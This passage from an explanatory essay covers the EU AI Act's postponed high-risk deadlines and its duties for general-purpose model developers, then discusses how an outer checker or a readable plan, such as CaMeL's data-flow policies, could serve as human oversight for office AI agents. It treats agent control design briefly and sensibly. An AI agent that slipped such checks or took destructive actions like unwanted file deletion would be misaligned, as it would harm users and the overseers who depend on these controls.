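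These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft and cars follow a different route, in which their own regulators bring the Act's requirements into sector rules. EASA responded to that task with its 2025 proposal.

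Since August 2025, the Act has also placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. For the most capable models, these include testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The duties apply however customers use the model, so they cover a general agent more directly than the high-risk list does, but they don't require the agent's planning to be separate or readable.

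An outer checker is also harder to specify for office work than for a car. The distance rule works because a collision means much the same thing on every trip, whereas deleting a file may be what one user wants and a disaster for another. CaMeL's policies on who may receive which data are probably the nearest equivalent to that rule. A company that sells a high-risk agent could use a readable program of that kind as evidence of human oversight and logging. That would give it some reason to keep the plan outside the network, although the law lets it offer other evidence instead.
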